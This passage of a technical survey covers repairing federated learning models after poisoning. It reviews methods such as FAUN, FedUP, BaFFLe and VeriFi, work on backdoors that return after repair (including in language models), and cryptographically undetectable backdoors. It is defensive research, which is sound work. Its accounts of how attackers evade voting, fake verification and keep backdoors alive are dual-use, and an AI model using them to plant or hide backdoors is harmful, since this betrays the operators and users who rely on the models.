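The argument for distillation fails if the unlabelled data contain the trigger. Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding triggered images to the distillation data for MNIST, and the repaired model stayed clean as long as triggered images made up less than 10% of the data. They consider this a comfortable margin for natural triggers as well, since they counted 21 striped cars among 6,000 images in CIFAR-10, or about 0.4%.

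But the 10% limit comes from an artificial pattern on handwritten digits, and nothing suggests that a natural feature would have the same limit. A natural feature can also be much more common than striped cars. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that student models trained on clean data lose backdoors with ordinary triggers but can keep those tied to patterns that occur naturally in the data.

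The repair can also fail if the server hasn't identified every attacker. In one MNIST test, four attackers each planted a quarter of a trigger. After the server subtracted one attacker's updates and distilled the model, that attacker's quarter no longer worked, but the whole trigger still did. Removing two attackers' updates was enough to disable the whole trigger. When the four attackers used separate triggers with different target digits, subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors intact, but distillation then weakened them considerably. Distillation can therefore remove backdoors planted by attackers the server has missed, but not reliably.

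### Subtracting early

Subtracting an attacker's updates leaves an error that builds up over the rounds in which honest clients react to the attack. *FedTrident* (2026) therefore subtracts the updates as soon as the server bans the attacker, and skips distillation. It defends a model that classifies road surfaces from car camera images against attackers who relabel pictures of flooded roads as dry. The server filters updates in every round and keeps a rating for each client, which rises when the filter accepts an update and falls when it rejects one. When the rating reaches its minimum, the server bans the client and subtracts the running total of that client's accepted updates.

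With 30 malicious clients out of 100, *FedTrident* reports that attack success returned to the level seen in training without an attack. The filter had already removed many corrupt updates, so it's hard to attribute this result to subtraction. The published algorithm also seems to subtract too little. It divides the sum of the malicious updates by the number of clients in the round, but the server averaged only over the clients that passed the filter. If 14 of 20 pass, the algorithm removes only 70% of what the attacker contributed. A formula elsewhere in the paper correctly divides by the number that passed.

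### FAUN: subtracting a strengthened attack

FAUN, the method Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, keeps only the last few updates from each attacker, ten in the main test, rather than a running total over the attacker's whole history. It assumes that attackers push the model in much the same direction throughout, and it also needs a small set of clean reference data.

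For each attacker $i$, the server averages the stored updates to get $\bar g_i$. It then looks for a small addition $\delta_i$ that would make the attack as harmful as possible on the clean data:

$$\delta_i = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\hat w_t - \bar g_i - \delta)$$

Here $\hat w_t$ is the current model, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss on the clean data, and $\epsilon$ limits the length of the addition. The search takes 30 small steps, each of which raises the loss. The server averages $\bar g_i + \delta_i$ over all the attackers to get $\bar g_t^*$ and updates the model by

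$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \eta\,\mathcal{A}(\text{honest gradients}) - \lambda_t\,\bar g_t^*$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{A}$ the aggregation rule. The factor $\lambda_t$ is 1 for the first few rounds, usually ten, and 0 afterwards. The honest clients thus train during the removal as well as after it.

The signs in these formulas are inconsistent. The paper defines an update as a gradient, which the server subtracts during ordinary training, so subtracting an attacker's gradient again would repeat the attack. The rule cancels the attack only if the stored updates are changes in the weights. Even then, the added term $\delta_i$ has the wrong sign. The search chooses it to make the model $\hat w_t - \bar g_i - \delta_i$ as bad as possible, and with one attacker the update rule moves the model to exactly that point, apart from the honest clients' contribution. Zhao and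 colleagues describe the idea as finding the worst that an attacker could have done and moving the model in the opposite direction, which would require plus signs in the search.

Their code may have the right signs. It's also possible that the extra push damaged the backdoor along with everything else, and that honest training then restored the accuracy. Their experiments can't settle this because they don't separate the effect of the strengthened direction from that of plain subtraction.

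The repair worked well in tests. On CIFAR-10, FAUN cut attack success from 88.2% to 1.3% and left clean accuracy at 84.4%, compared with 0.2% and 84.5% for retraining. An untargeted attack had lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 31.3%, and FAUN restored it to 82.2%, about two points short of retraining. On a news classification task, FAUN cut attack success from 44.2% to 2.7%. Two rounds of subtraction brought a backdoor's success rate below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%.

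Zhao and colleagues also compared FAUN with three rebuilding methods on MNIST, with six attackers among 20 clients.

| Method | Rounds | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Attack success after backdoor | Accuracy after backdoor | Time after backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 50 | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 200 | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 200 | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
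| Crab | 200 | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Retraining | 200 | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

FAUN has only 50 rounds, which Zhao and colleagues suggest might seem a disadvantage, but it starts from a model that has already trained for 200 rounds. They describe the other methods as starting from scratch, although Crab was designed not to. The comparison would be fairer if it included other methods that start from the finished model, such as subtraction followed by honest training, but it includes none.

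All the methods removed the backdoor, so they differ mainly in accuracy and time. FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than the retraining they are meant to replace. Jiang and colleagues also found FedRecover slower than retraining. Cao and colleagues reported that FedRecover reduces the clients' work, which is compatible with a longer running time.

### FedUP: pruning the contested weights

FAUN keeps a record of ten rounds, while *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) uses only the models that clients sent in the latest round. FedUP needs no clean data. It removes large, influential weights that differ between the attackers' models and those of honest clients, which is almost the opposite of activation-based pruning.

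The server averages the attackers' models and the honest clients' models separately. For each weight it then calculates

$$\text{score} = (\bar w_{\text{attackers}} - \bar w_{\text{honest}})^2 \times w_{\text{global}}$$

where $w_{\text{global}}$ is the weight's value in the previous global model. Take a weight of 0.8 that the attackers moved to 0.9 and the honest clients to 0.5. Its score is 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128. A weight of 0.1 with the same disagreement scores 0.016, so the server prunes the larger one first. It sets the highest-scoring weights in each convolutional and fully connected layer to zero, using the average of the honest models as the starting point, and the honest clients train the result for a few rounds.

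Under the published formula, a weight of −0.8 would score −0.128 and rank near the bottom of the list, although it matters just as much as a weight of 0.8 with the same disagreement. The text refers to large magnitudes, so the formula should presumably use the absolute value.

Romandini and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5, 10 or 20 clients, 30% to just under half of whom planted a backdoor. The method cut attack success from 73–93% to 2–5%, within about a point of what retraining achieved. Clean accuracy fell by at most two points. The honest clients needed one to three rounds to recover, while retraining took 23 to 56.

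Their further tests support the choice of weights. Ten rounds of honest training without pruning weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it, and pruning random weights helped only a little. Pruning the attackers' largest weights, without regard to the honest models, removed the backdoor, but the model then typically took eight to ten rounds to recover. NoT, which reverses the signs of the first layer's weights and then uses honest training to repair the damage, needed five to 20 rounds.

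The share of weights to prune is harder to choose than these results suggest. Romandini and colleagues give a formula that prunes more when clients' updates are similar, because corrupt changes then stand out better and honest knowledge is easier to relearn. For the similar clients in their experiments, the formula gives about 14%, though they state about 10%. The main results instead report the best share for each scenario, between 3% and 12%, which an operator can't find without measuring attack success. Romandini and colleagues say that slightly higher or lower shares make little difference. In a separate test of removing an ordinary client, they pruned 30%, twice the formula's maximum.

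In another test, the server accused an honest client. Overall accuracy fell by at most two points and recovered within two to five rounds. Accuracy on the accused client's own data fell by five to 15 points, but stayed above the model's accuracy on test data. The clients' data were not very unusual, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen to a client who holds the only examples of something.

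An attacker could also use false accusations to provoke repeated repairs and keep the model from settling. FedUP therefore waits a minimum interval between repairs, for example ten rounds, and each repair handles together all the clients detected since the last one.

### Where the list of attackers comes from

Only *FedTrident*'s repair includes its own way to identify attackers. Wu, Zhu and colleagues leave detection out of scope, and Zhao and colleagues assume that it has succeeded. If a filter could recognise corrupt updates when they arrived, there would be little to repair, so these methods need information that the server didn't have at that point.

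Sometimes the evidence accumulates, as *FedTrident*'s ratings do. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes a similar approach, FedRemover, which identifies attackers by how consistent their performance is and then removes their influence. Evidence can also come from the attack itself if someone uses the backdoor and the operator catches an input containing the trigger.

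Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Never Too Late* (2022), start from one such input. They designed their method for attackers who behave honestly in most rounds and poison only a few. In their example on MNIST, three attackers among 100 clients poisoned five rounds, with three attack-free rounds between attacks. The backdoor reached a success rate of about 94%, and an existing detector flagged nothing.

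The server has kept the global model from every round. It runs the caught input through all of them and compares each output with that of the finished model. A sudden rise in similarity identifies an attack round, but a high similarity alone doesn't, because every later model has the backdoor once it is in place. If the similarity over five rounds is 0.10, 0.12, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.90, the attackers probably attacked in the third and fifth rounds. The method uses three measures of similarity, and three anomaly detectors vote on which jumps are suspicious.

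Next, the server counts how often each client took part in the suspicious rounds and flags those that appear repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues calculate that an attacker is 25 times as likely as an honest client to appear twice. Because honest clients are far more numerous, a client that appears twice can still be more likely to be honest than to be an attacker. With three attackers and 97 honest clients, the odds that such a client is an attacker are 25 × 3 to 97, or a probability of about 44%.

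Finally, the server subtracts the flagged clients' updates and multiplies the remaining weights by a constant to make up for the missing contributions.

### How well tracing works

Zeng and colleagues summarise their results as about 80% accuracy in finding attack rounds and about 50% in finding attackers. The 80% is precision, the share of flagged rounds that were attack rounds. When every attacker used the whole trigger, precision was between 82% and 88%, but the method found only 35% to 63% of the attack rounds. It did worst when there were many attack rounds, because later attacks hardly change the output of a model that already has the backdoor.

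Between 46% and 79% of the clients it flagged were attackers, and it found between 41% and 83% of all attackers.

| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whole trigger | 98.5% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, split trigger | 98.9% | 95.5% | 98.4% | 18.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whole trigger | 87.5% | 82.2% | 99.5% | 8.0% |
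| Fashion-MNIST, split trigger | 85.3% | 79.9% | 99.8% | 18.9% |

The performance drop of 5% to 6% that the paper highlights matches its results on Fashion-MNIST, while performance on MNIST fell by 1.6 to 3.5 points. Subtraction did far less damage here than in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests, where accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell to 25.9% before distillation. One likely reason is that their attacker had taken part in every round, so the server had to subtract much more, including anything useful the model had learned from the attacker.

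The remaining attack success probably comes from both errors in the list of attackers and the limits of subtraction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this repair with the correct list, then trained the model further with the honest clients. The backdoor's success rate was 0.4% on MNIST and zero on Fashion-MNIST, although the extra training may account for part of the difference.

Tracing may also do worse outside the simulation. The method relies on the same attackers appearing together in several attack rounds, and in Zeng and colleagues' standard attack, all three attackers take part in all five attack rounds. But if the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, a given three will be together only about once in 1,350 rounds. Real attackers could attack only in rounds when the server happened to pick some of them, or they could use a larger group in which nobody appears often.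 Zeng and colleagues found that a group of 15, each attacking once, planted a weaker backdoor more slowly. They also acknowledge that the method might not work against attackers who appear no more often than honest clients.

The server must also recognise that the caught input contains a trigger. Zeng and colleagues consider this easy because a backdoor always produces the attacker's chosen answer, but a single wrong answer isn't enough to show that pattern. If the server mistook an ordinary error for a backdoor, it would look for attackers who had nothing to do with the error.

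Tracing needs the global model from every round, a record of who took part, and the updates to subtract, so it loses most of the direct repairs' storage savings. On-off attackers are also a problem for FAUN and FedUP. By the time someone catches a triggered input, the attackers may have behaved honestly for many rounds. FAUN would then average ten honest updates and subtract them, and FedUP would compare two sets of honest models and prune whatever happened to differ. Romandini and colleagues' experiments avoid this case by removing the attackers in a round when they are misbehaving. Wu, Zhu and colleagues' running totals would still contain the attack, however long ago it happened.

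## Testing whether the repair worked

After a repair, the server should test both whether the corruption is gone and whether the useful knowledge is still there, because a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. *CrowdGuard* (2022), which proposes that clients inspect one another's models, gives an extreme example in which twenty clients with very different data, nine of them malicious, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the server took the median of the updates instead of their average, the backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to zero, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 10%, no better than random guessing. The median is an aggregation rule, not a repair, but a repair that ruined the model would also get a perfect score for removing the backdoor.

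### What the usual tests measure

The most direct test for a backdoor is the attack success rate. A low rate shows that the tested trigger no longer works on the current model. It doesn't rule out other triggers, altered versions of the same trigger, or a backdoor that could start working again after a little more training.

A real server usually can't run this test because it lacks the trigger, as Andreina, Marson and colleagues point out in *BaFFLe* (2020). *SCRUB-FL* notes that the server usually doesn't know after training which clients were malicious either. CRFL's certificate doesn't need the trigger, but it needs assumptions about the strength of the attack. The server could also search the repaired model for a trigger, but *BadFU* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse couldn't confidently detect a backdoor in a federated model and flagged a harmless class in a clean one.

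Measuring clean accuracy requires only labelled examples from the task, so a real server can often do it or ask clients to. High clean accuracy shows that the model still works on average for inputs like those in the test set, but it is no evidence that a backdoor has been removed.

If a repaired model behaves like one retrained from scratch, the repair probably removed what it should have and kept the rest. Experimenters can make this comparison because their simulated clients are always available for retraining, but some of a real server's clients may have left. A server that did retrain could use the new model instead of repairing the old one.

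Comparing the repaired model with a retrained one can also mislead. Two models with the same 90% accuracy can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones. Comparing weights is unreliable too, because two honest training runs can produce models that have quite different weights but behave much alike. A bound such as FedRecover's limits the distance between the repaired and retrained weights without any retraining, but neural networks don't meet its assumptions. If the server misses some attackers, the retrained model may also have a backdoor, and a repaired model with the same backdoor would match it.

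In membership inference, a test from privacy research, the tester guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. The guess usually relies on models being more confident about examples they have trained on. If the guesses are no better than chance for a removed client's data, the model's outputs no longer seem to reveal that it trained on those examples. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *VERIFI*, found that this test couldn't confirm removal even after full retraining, which they attribute to the other clients' contributions. For poisoning, the test also requires the attackers' examples, and passing it would be weak evidence of repair, because a model could show no sign of having trained on the particular images that taught it a backdoor and still respond to the trigger.

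### BaFFLe: letting clients vote

Andreina and colleagues look for a backdoor's side effects instead of its trigger. They expect a new backdoor to change how often the model makes mistakes on one or two classes, and they ask clients to check for this on their own data.

In each round, the server sends the new global model and a history of recently accepted models to a random set of validating clients. For each class $y$, a client measures the share of its examples that belong to $y$ and get a wrong label, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. It then calculates how much each error changed from one model to the next:

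$$v(y) = \text{err}_{\text{old}}(y) - \text{err}_{\text{new}}(y)$$

With ten classes and two kinds of error, comparing two consecutive models gives a list of 20 numbers. Suppose a client has 200 images. The old model mislabeled four of them as birds, and the new one mislabels 12. The error rose from 2% to 6%, so the change (old minus new) is −4 percentage points. If this number stayed within half a point of zero in recent rounds, the new model stands out.

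The client measures how far the new list is from its nearest neighbours among the earlier lists, relative to how close together those neighbours are. If the result is higher than the recent average, the client votes to reject the model. If the votes to reject reach a quorum, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model. BaFFLe works under secure aggregation because clients examine only the merged model.

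Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on handwriting data with 3,550 clients. One client attacked by model replacement, and none of the ten validating clients had examples of the backdoor. With a history of 20 rounds and a quorum of five, BaFFLe caught every attack and wrongly rejected at most 4.3% of clean rounds. A server checking alone with 1% to 10% of the data wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10. When the history was cut from 20 rounds to ten, BaFFLe missed every attack on the handwriting data.

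The researchers also tested BaFFLe against attackers who knew the method and adjusted their updates until nothing looked unusual on their own data. BaFFLe still detected at least 95% of these attacks. An attacker doesn't know what the other clients' data look like, so they can't easily control an update's side effects on that data.

### When honest clients vote wrongly

The same differences in data also cause honest clients to miss attacks, because some clients have no images on which the side effects appear. If every honest client judged correctly, ten validators with a quorum of five would reach the right result even if four were attackers. The four couldn't reject a clean model by themselves, and the six honest clients could still reject a poisoned one. In the tests with adaptive attackers, however, up to five of the ten validators judged the model wrongly.

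If $n$ clients validate, $n_M$ of them are malicious and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones miss the attack, the honest clients who notice it must outnumber the attackers:

$$(1 - \rho)(n - n_M) > n_M$$

For ten validators and $\rho = 0.5$, this allows three attackers. The margin is thin because the quorum must be at least four to stop the attackers from rejecting clean models on their own, and only three or four of the seven honest clients would notice an attack.

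The calculation also assumes that honest clients who miss attacks don't reject clean models. If half of them did, honest clients would cast as many votes against a clean model as against a poisoned one, and no quorum could separate the two. The low rate of false alarms suggests this didn't happen in Andreina and colleagues' tests, where clients' data differed only moderately.

Others have had less success with BaFFLe. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested it on three image and two text datasets with ten clients, four of them malicious. BaFFLe lowered attack success by about 26 percentage points when clients had similar data and 25 when they didn't, but the attack still succeeded more than 45% of the time on average in both cases. These were hard conditions for BaFFLe. Four attackers exceed the limit of three, and with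 a quorum of five, five of the six honest clients had to vote against a poisoned model to reject it if the attackers voted for it. The history was also only ten rounds long.

A CIFAR-10 test in *CrowdGuard* found that the constrain-and-scale attack still reached 80% success under BaFFLe. Both papers propose rival defences, but they give the same plausible explanation. BaFFLe examines only the model's final predictions on ordinary data, and a careful attacker tries to leave those unchanged.

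BaFFLe is also better suited to checking a training round than a repair. When the repair comes at the end of training, BaFFLe compares the repaired model with a history of poisoned models. A repair that removed the backdoor but made one class several points less accurate would look suspicious, while a repair that did nothing would pass.

### Markers from the departing client

Gao and colleagues designed VeriFi for honest clients who leave and want to check that the server has removed their influence. The obvious check is whether the model gets worse on the client's data. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 clients, the finished model correctly classified 87% of one client's images if the client stayed to the end, and 85% if it left early and the server did nothing to remove its influence. They conclude that the model retained the client's influence, but accuracy can't show whether that or similar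 images from other clients explains the result.

VeriFi therefore has the client mark the model before leaving. In the version that worked best, the client selects examples that the model finds very hard, such as sevens that look like twos. It relabels them as twos, trains its local model on them and sends the update. This lowers the global model's loss on the relabelled examples. If the server then removes the client's influence, the loss should rise again, so the client monitors it for the next few rounds. In a CIFAR-10 test with full retraining, the loss rose from 12.3 to 28.1. It also rose clearly when the server used Krum or the median, though these methods mostly blocked an alternative marker, a small backdoor.

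Marking makes the model less accurate, since the client deliberately teaches it some wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the finished model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The check can also fail. In one test, a malicious participant saved an old global model and uploaded it after the server had removed the client's influence. When the saved model came from outside the marking period, the markers showed no change, so the client would have left believing that its data were gone.

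None of this helps when the departing client is the attacker. An attacker can keep a backdoor in place by reporting that the repair succeeded, or disrupt training by reporting that it failed and provoking another repair. The marking step would also give the attacker another chance to send a corrupt update.

### VERIFUL: who checks what

Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, describe a general framework called VERIFUL for checking the removal of a client's influence. The checks can come from the departing client, the remaining clients, the server or an outside auditor. The framework has five goals:

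- **Completeness:** the removed data no longer influence the model.
- **Correctness:** whoever did the removal followed the agreed procedure exactly.
- **Exclusivity:** the remaining clients' contributions are intact.
- **Timeliness:** the removal happens without undue delay.
- **Reversibility:** the server can undo the removal if the client changes its mind.

For malicious data, the paper prioritizes completeness (whether the corruption is gone) and exclusivity (whether the useful knowledge remains).

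A repair can be carried out correctly and still be incomplete. With a zero-knowledge proof, a server can show, without revealing the data involved, that it calculated the new weights by a given procedure. But even if it proves that it pruned exactly the neurons the clients voted for, the model may still have a backdoor. Testing the model provides evidence about completeness, but VERIFUL warns that a dishonest party can fabricate test results without running the procedure.

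Some of the suggested pass marks also need care, such as a drop of more than 90% in performance on the removed client's data. That threshold makes sense for triggered images with the attacker's labels. For ordinary images, such a drop would be a bad sign, because a model retrained without the client would still classify most of them correctly. The paper illustrates the framework with a hypothetical group of hospitals and reports no measurements.

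### Backdoors that return after a repair

A backdoor can lie dormant after a repair, so even a tester who has the exact trigger can wrongly conclude that it is gone. The main experiments on these residual backdoors used centrally trained models. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired poisoned image classifiers with several existing methods. They then trained the repaired models for five more epochs on a small set of images (1,000 for CIFAR-10), of which between one and ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. A model that had never been poisoned learned very little from so few poisoned examples, so a repaired model that quickly returned to the attacker's answer had probably kept part of the backdoor.

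The table shows averages over four backdoors for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. ANP prunes the model, FST fine-tunes it, and BTI reconstructs the trigger.

| Model | Attack success before the test | Attack success after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired with BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
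| Repaired with the exact trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |

FST had reduced attack success to the level of a model that had never been poisoned, yet the backdoor came back almost completely. Across all the settings that Min and colleagues summarise, attack success returned to about 82% in models repaired with ANP and 85% in those repaired with FST.

Attack success stayed low when the repair had used real triggered images with the correct labels, but this repair may not have erased the backdoor. For a trigger that blends noise into the whole image, the test raised attack success to only 4.9% in the repaired model, compared with 8.1% in the never-poisoned model. The repair may have taught the model to resist the trigger, which would explain the lower rate.

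Zhu, Liang and Wu (*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, 2024) and Min and colleagues also found that altered triggers could reactivate backdoors in repaired models without further training. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, attack success rose by 66 percentage points on average. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still treats such reactivation as a realistic threat.

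Larger models show the same pattern. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a repaired language model went from 0% to 100% attack success after one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, while the clean base model stayed at 0%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models repaired by earlier methods returned to high attack success with as few as 50 poisoned examples. Its own repair, which removes particular directions from the weights, resisted this for longer.

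These models weren't federated either, and averaging many clients' updates might weaken or help preserve what is left of a backdoor. But the problem could be worse in federated learning, because training often continues after a repair and any attacker the server has missed can then supply more poisoned examples. A faded backdoor can also recover without new poisoning. This happened in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image task, although nobody had tried to repair that model.

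### Too close to the poisoned model

Min and colleagues explain the returning backdoors by looking at models that lie between the poisoned one and the repaired one. They mix the two sets of weights in different proportions:

$$w(t) = (1 - t)\,w_{\text{poisoned}} + t\,w_{\text{repaired}}$$

Researchers measure how often the backdoor works at points along a straight line from the poisoned model's weights to the repaired model's weights. If a weight is 0.8 in the poisoned model and 0.4 in the repaired one, it is 0.6 halfway along this line.

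For most repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the poisoned model made up more than about half of the mixture. For the repair that used the exact trigger, attack success stayed at or below 2% until the poisoned model's share exceeded 80%. On this account, ordinary repairs stop soon after the trigger stops working. The repaired model is then still close to the poisoned one, and a little poisoned training can push it back.

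Further training doesn't have to follow a straight line between two models, so the mixtures alone don't prove the explanation. Stronger evidence comes from a repair that Min and colleagues designed to move the model further away. Path-Aware Minimization, or PAM, trains on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. At each step it looks a distance $r$ back towards the poisoned model, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the current model:

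$$\tilde w = w + r\,\frac{w_{\text{poisoned}} - w}{\|w_{\text{poisoned}} - w\|}, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\tilde w)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a model has a single weight of 0.4, the poisoned value is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.1, PAM calculates the gradient at 0.5, where the backdoor may still be active, and uses it to update the original weight of 0.4. Training therefore continues even after the trigger has stopped working on the current model.

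In the table's setting, PAM reduced attack success to 2.2%, and the test raised it only to 4.6%. The results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Attack success after the test averaged 7.5% there and was 14.3% for one backdoor, although the paper's text reports an average below 4.5% on all three datasets. PAM also lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny-ImageNet.

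A server could run PAM without the real trigger, but PAM depends on a good reconstruction of it. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues also used different values of $r$ for different backdoors. An operator who doesn't know the attack couldn't do that, but it may not matter much, because the reported results changed little once $r$ was above 0.3. Checking the repair is harder than running PAM, because the further-training test needs examples with the attacker's trigger.

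### Measuring what remains inside the model

Zhu and colleagues measure residual backdoors without further training. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares the neurons inside three models: the poisoned one, the repaired one and a clean one that was never attacked. The calculation has three steps:

1. In each layer of the poisoned model, find the neurons whose activity changes most when an input contains the trigger.
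2. Run triggered inputs through all three models and measure how similar the activity of those neurons is to their activity in the poisoned model.
3. Rescale the similarity so that the clean model scores 0 and the poisoned model scores 1, then average over the layers.

If $s_l$ is a model's similarity to the poisoned model in layer $l$, and there are $N$ layers, then

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{s_l(\text{repaired}) - s_l(\text{clean})}{s_l(\text{poisoned}) - s_l(\text{clean})}$$

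The poisoned model's similarity to itself is 1. If, in one layer, the repaired model's similarity to the poisoned model is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.4, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

The coefficient stayed high in repaired models even when attack success was close to zero. FST, for example, cut attack success to an average of 2.4% across seven backdoors but had a notably high coefficient. Zhu and colleagues point out that FST resets the network's last layer, which probably cuts the link between the backdoor neurons and the attacker's answer without changing the neurons much. For most backdoors, repaired models with higher coefficients were easier to reactivate with an altered trigger.

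But a high coefficient doesn't prove that a backdoor could work again. A model might detect a trigger and still give the correct output. A repaired model also starts from the poisoned model's weights, while the clean model comes from a separate training run in which the same neurons may have different functions. Some of the similarity between the repaired and poisoned models may therefore come from their shared origin rather than the backdoor.

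The reactivation results need similar caution, because altered triggers often fooled clean models too. When the tester had access to the weights of a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, altered triggers succeeded 93.9% of the time on repaired models and 85.0% of the time on clean ones. Averaged over four combinations of dataset and network, the figures were 79.3% and 61.7%. The difference between repaired and clean models is better evidence of a residual backdoor than the high success rate on repaired models.

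An operator couldn't calculate the coefficient anyway, because doing so requires both the trigger and a clean model. A server that had a clean model wouldn't need to repair the poisoned one.

### Losses that an average hides

Checking whether useful knowledge survived seems easier, because clients have ordinary test data. But average accuracy, the usual measure, can hide serious damage. Suppose 100 hospitals have test sets of the same size, and five treat a group of patients that the others rarely see. If the repaired model becomes much less accurate at those five hospitals, the average may fall only slightly.

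| Hospitals | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 95 with common cases | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| 5 with unusual cases | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Average of all 100 | 91.9% | 90.9% |

The model has become much less useful to five hospitals, but a one-point fall in average accuracy looks like an ordinary side effect. Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a rare class. If 100 of 10,000 test images show a rare disease and the model recognised 80 of them, forgetting the disease completely lowers average accuracy by only 0.8 points. Eighty new correct answers on common diseases would cancel out that fall.

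Average accuracy can even rise when the server ignores honest clients. In the *CrowdGuard* experiment, Krum discarded the updates of all 11 honest clients and kept one malicious update. Accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 62.0% in a round without an attack. Romandini and colleagues' test of a false accusation provides more direct evidence about repair, because the model's accuracy fell much more on the accused client's data than it did overall.

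Under VERIFUL's exclusivity goal, each remaining client tests the model on its own data before and after the removal. VERIFUL suggests accepting a change in accuracy of about half a percentage point. For a client with 200 test images, that is one image, so chance would cause many failures. A looser limit for small test sets would avoid these failures but also miss some real losses. A client that stores no examples of a rare class can't detect a loss of accuracy on that class.

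The server would have to look at the worst results as well as the average, and check each class separately. Secure aggregation makes this harder if it reveals only the sum of the clients' scores. Clients could instead report which range the change in their score falls into, so the server can count the clients in each range without seeing individual answers.

Attackers can lie in these reports too. BaFFLe protects against false votes by requiring a quorum, but a quorum would also overrule the five hospitals in the example, because a random group of ten validators would usually include at most one of them. Without a quorum, a few attackers could block a good repair by claiming that it had ruined their results. When only a few clients report a large loss, the server can't tell from the reports alone whether they are an honest minority harmed by the repair or attackers trying to undo it.

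## What can be proved about a repaired model

A test covers only the inputs someone tries, while a proof could in principle cover every input. CRFL's certificate and FedRecover's bound are attempts at such proofs, but both rest on assumptions that ordinary neural networks don't meet. More general results come from cryptography and the theory of computation. Some show limits on what anyone can learn by inspecting a model, and others show how to get reliable answers from it without inspection.

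### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, and the model will approve the loan.

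Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier $\tilde h$ with outputs −1 and 1 and produces a key. The other uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier. The black-box version of this definition considers only algorithms that query the classifier, while the white-box version also gives them all the weights.

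The black-box result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. If each message had exactly one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess would be right about once in $10^{77}$ tries. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

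Trigger inversion would fail against this backdoor even with access to the weights, because finding a working trigger would amount to forging a signature. But an inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, which the construction isn't designed to hide.

The white-box result hides the backdoor in the weights, but it covers only two narrow types of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of the form

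$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The weights $g_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The company draws the $g_i$ from a special distribution that looks like the usual one, so that adding the key to $x$ reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if two cosines are 0.6 and −0.2 and their output weights are 1 and 2, the weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the answer is 1. With the key, the sum is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 and the answer is −1.

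Telling the two distributions apart would require an inspector to solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers. The proof for the other type of model, a one-hidden-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving a few variables in random data (the sparse PCA problem). For both types, the company can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and even reveal its random numbers without exposing the backdoor. With the cosine backdoor, anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

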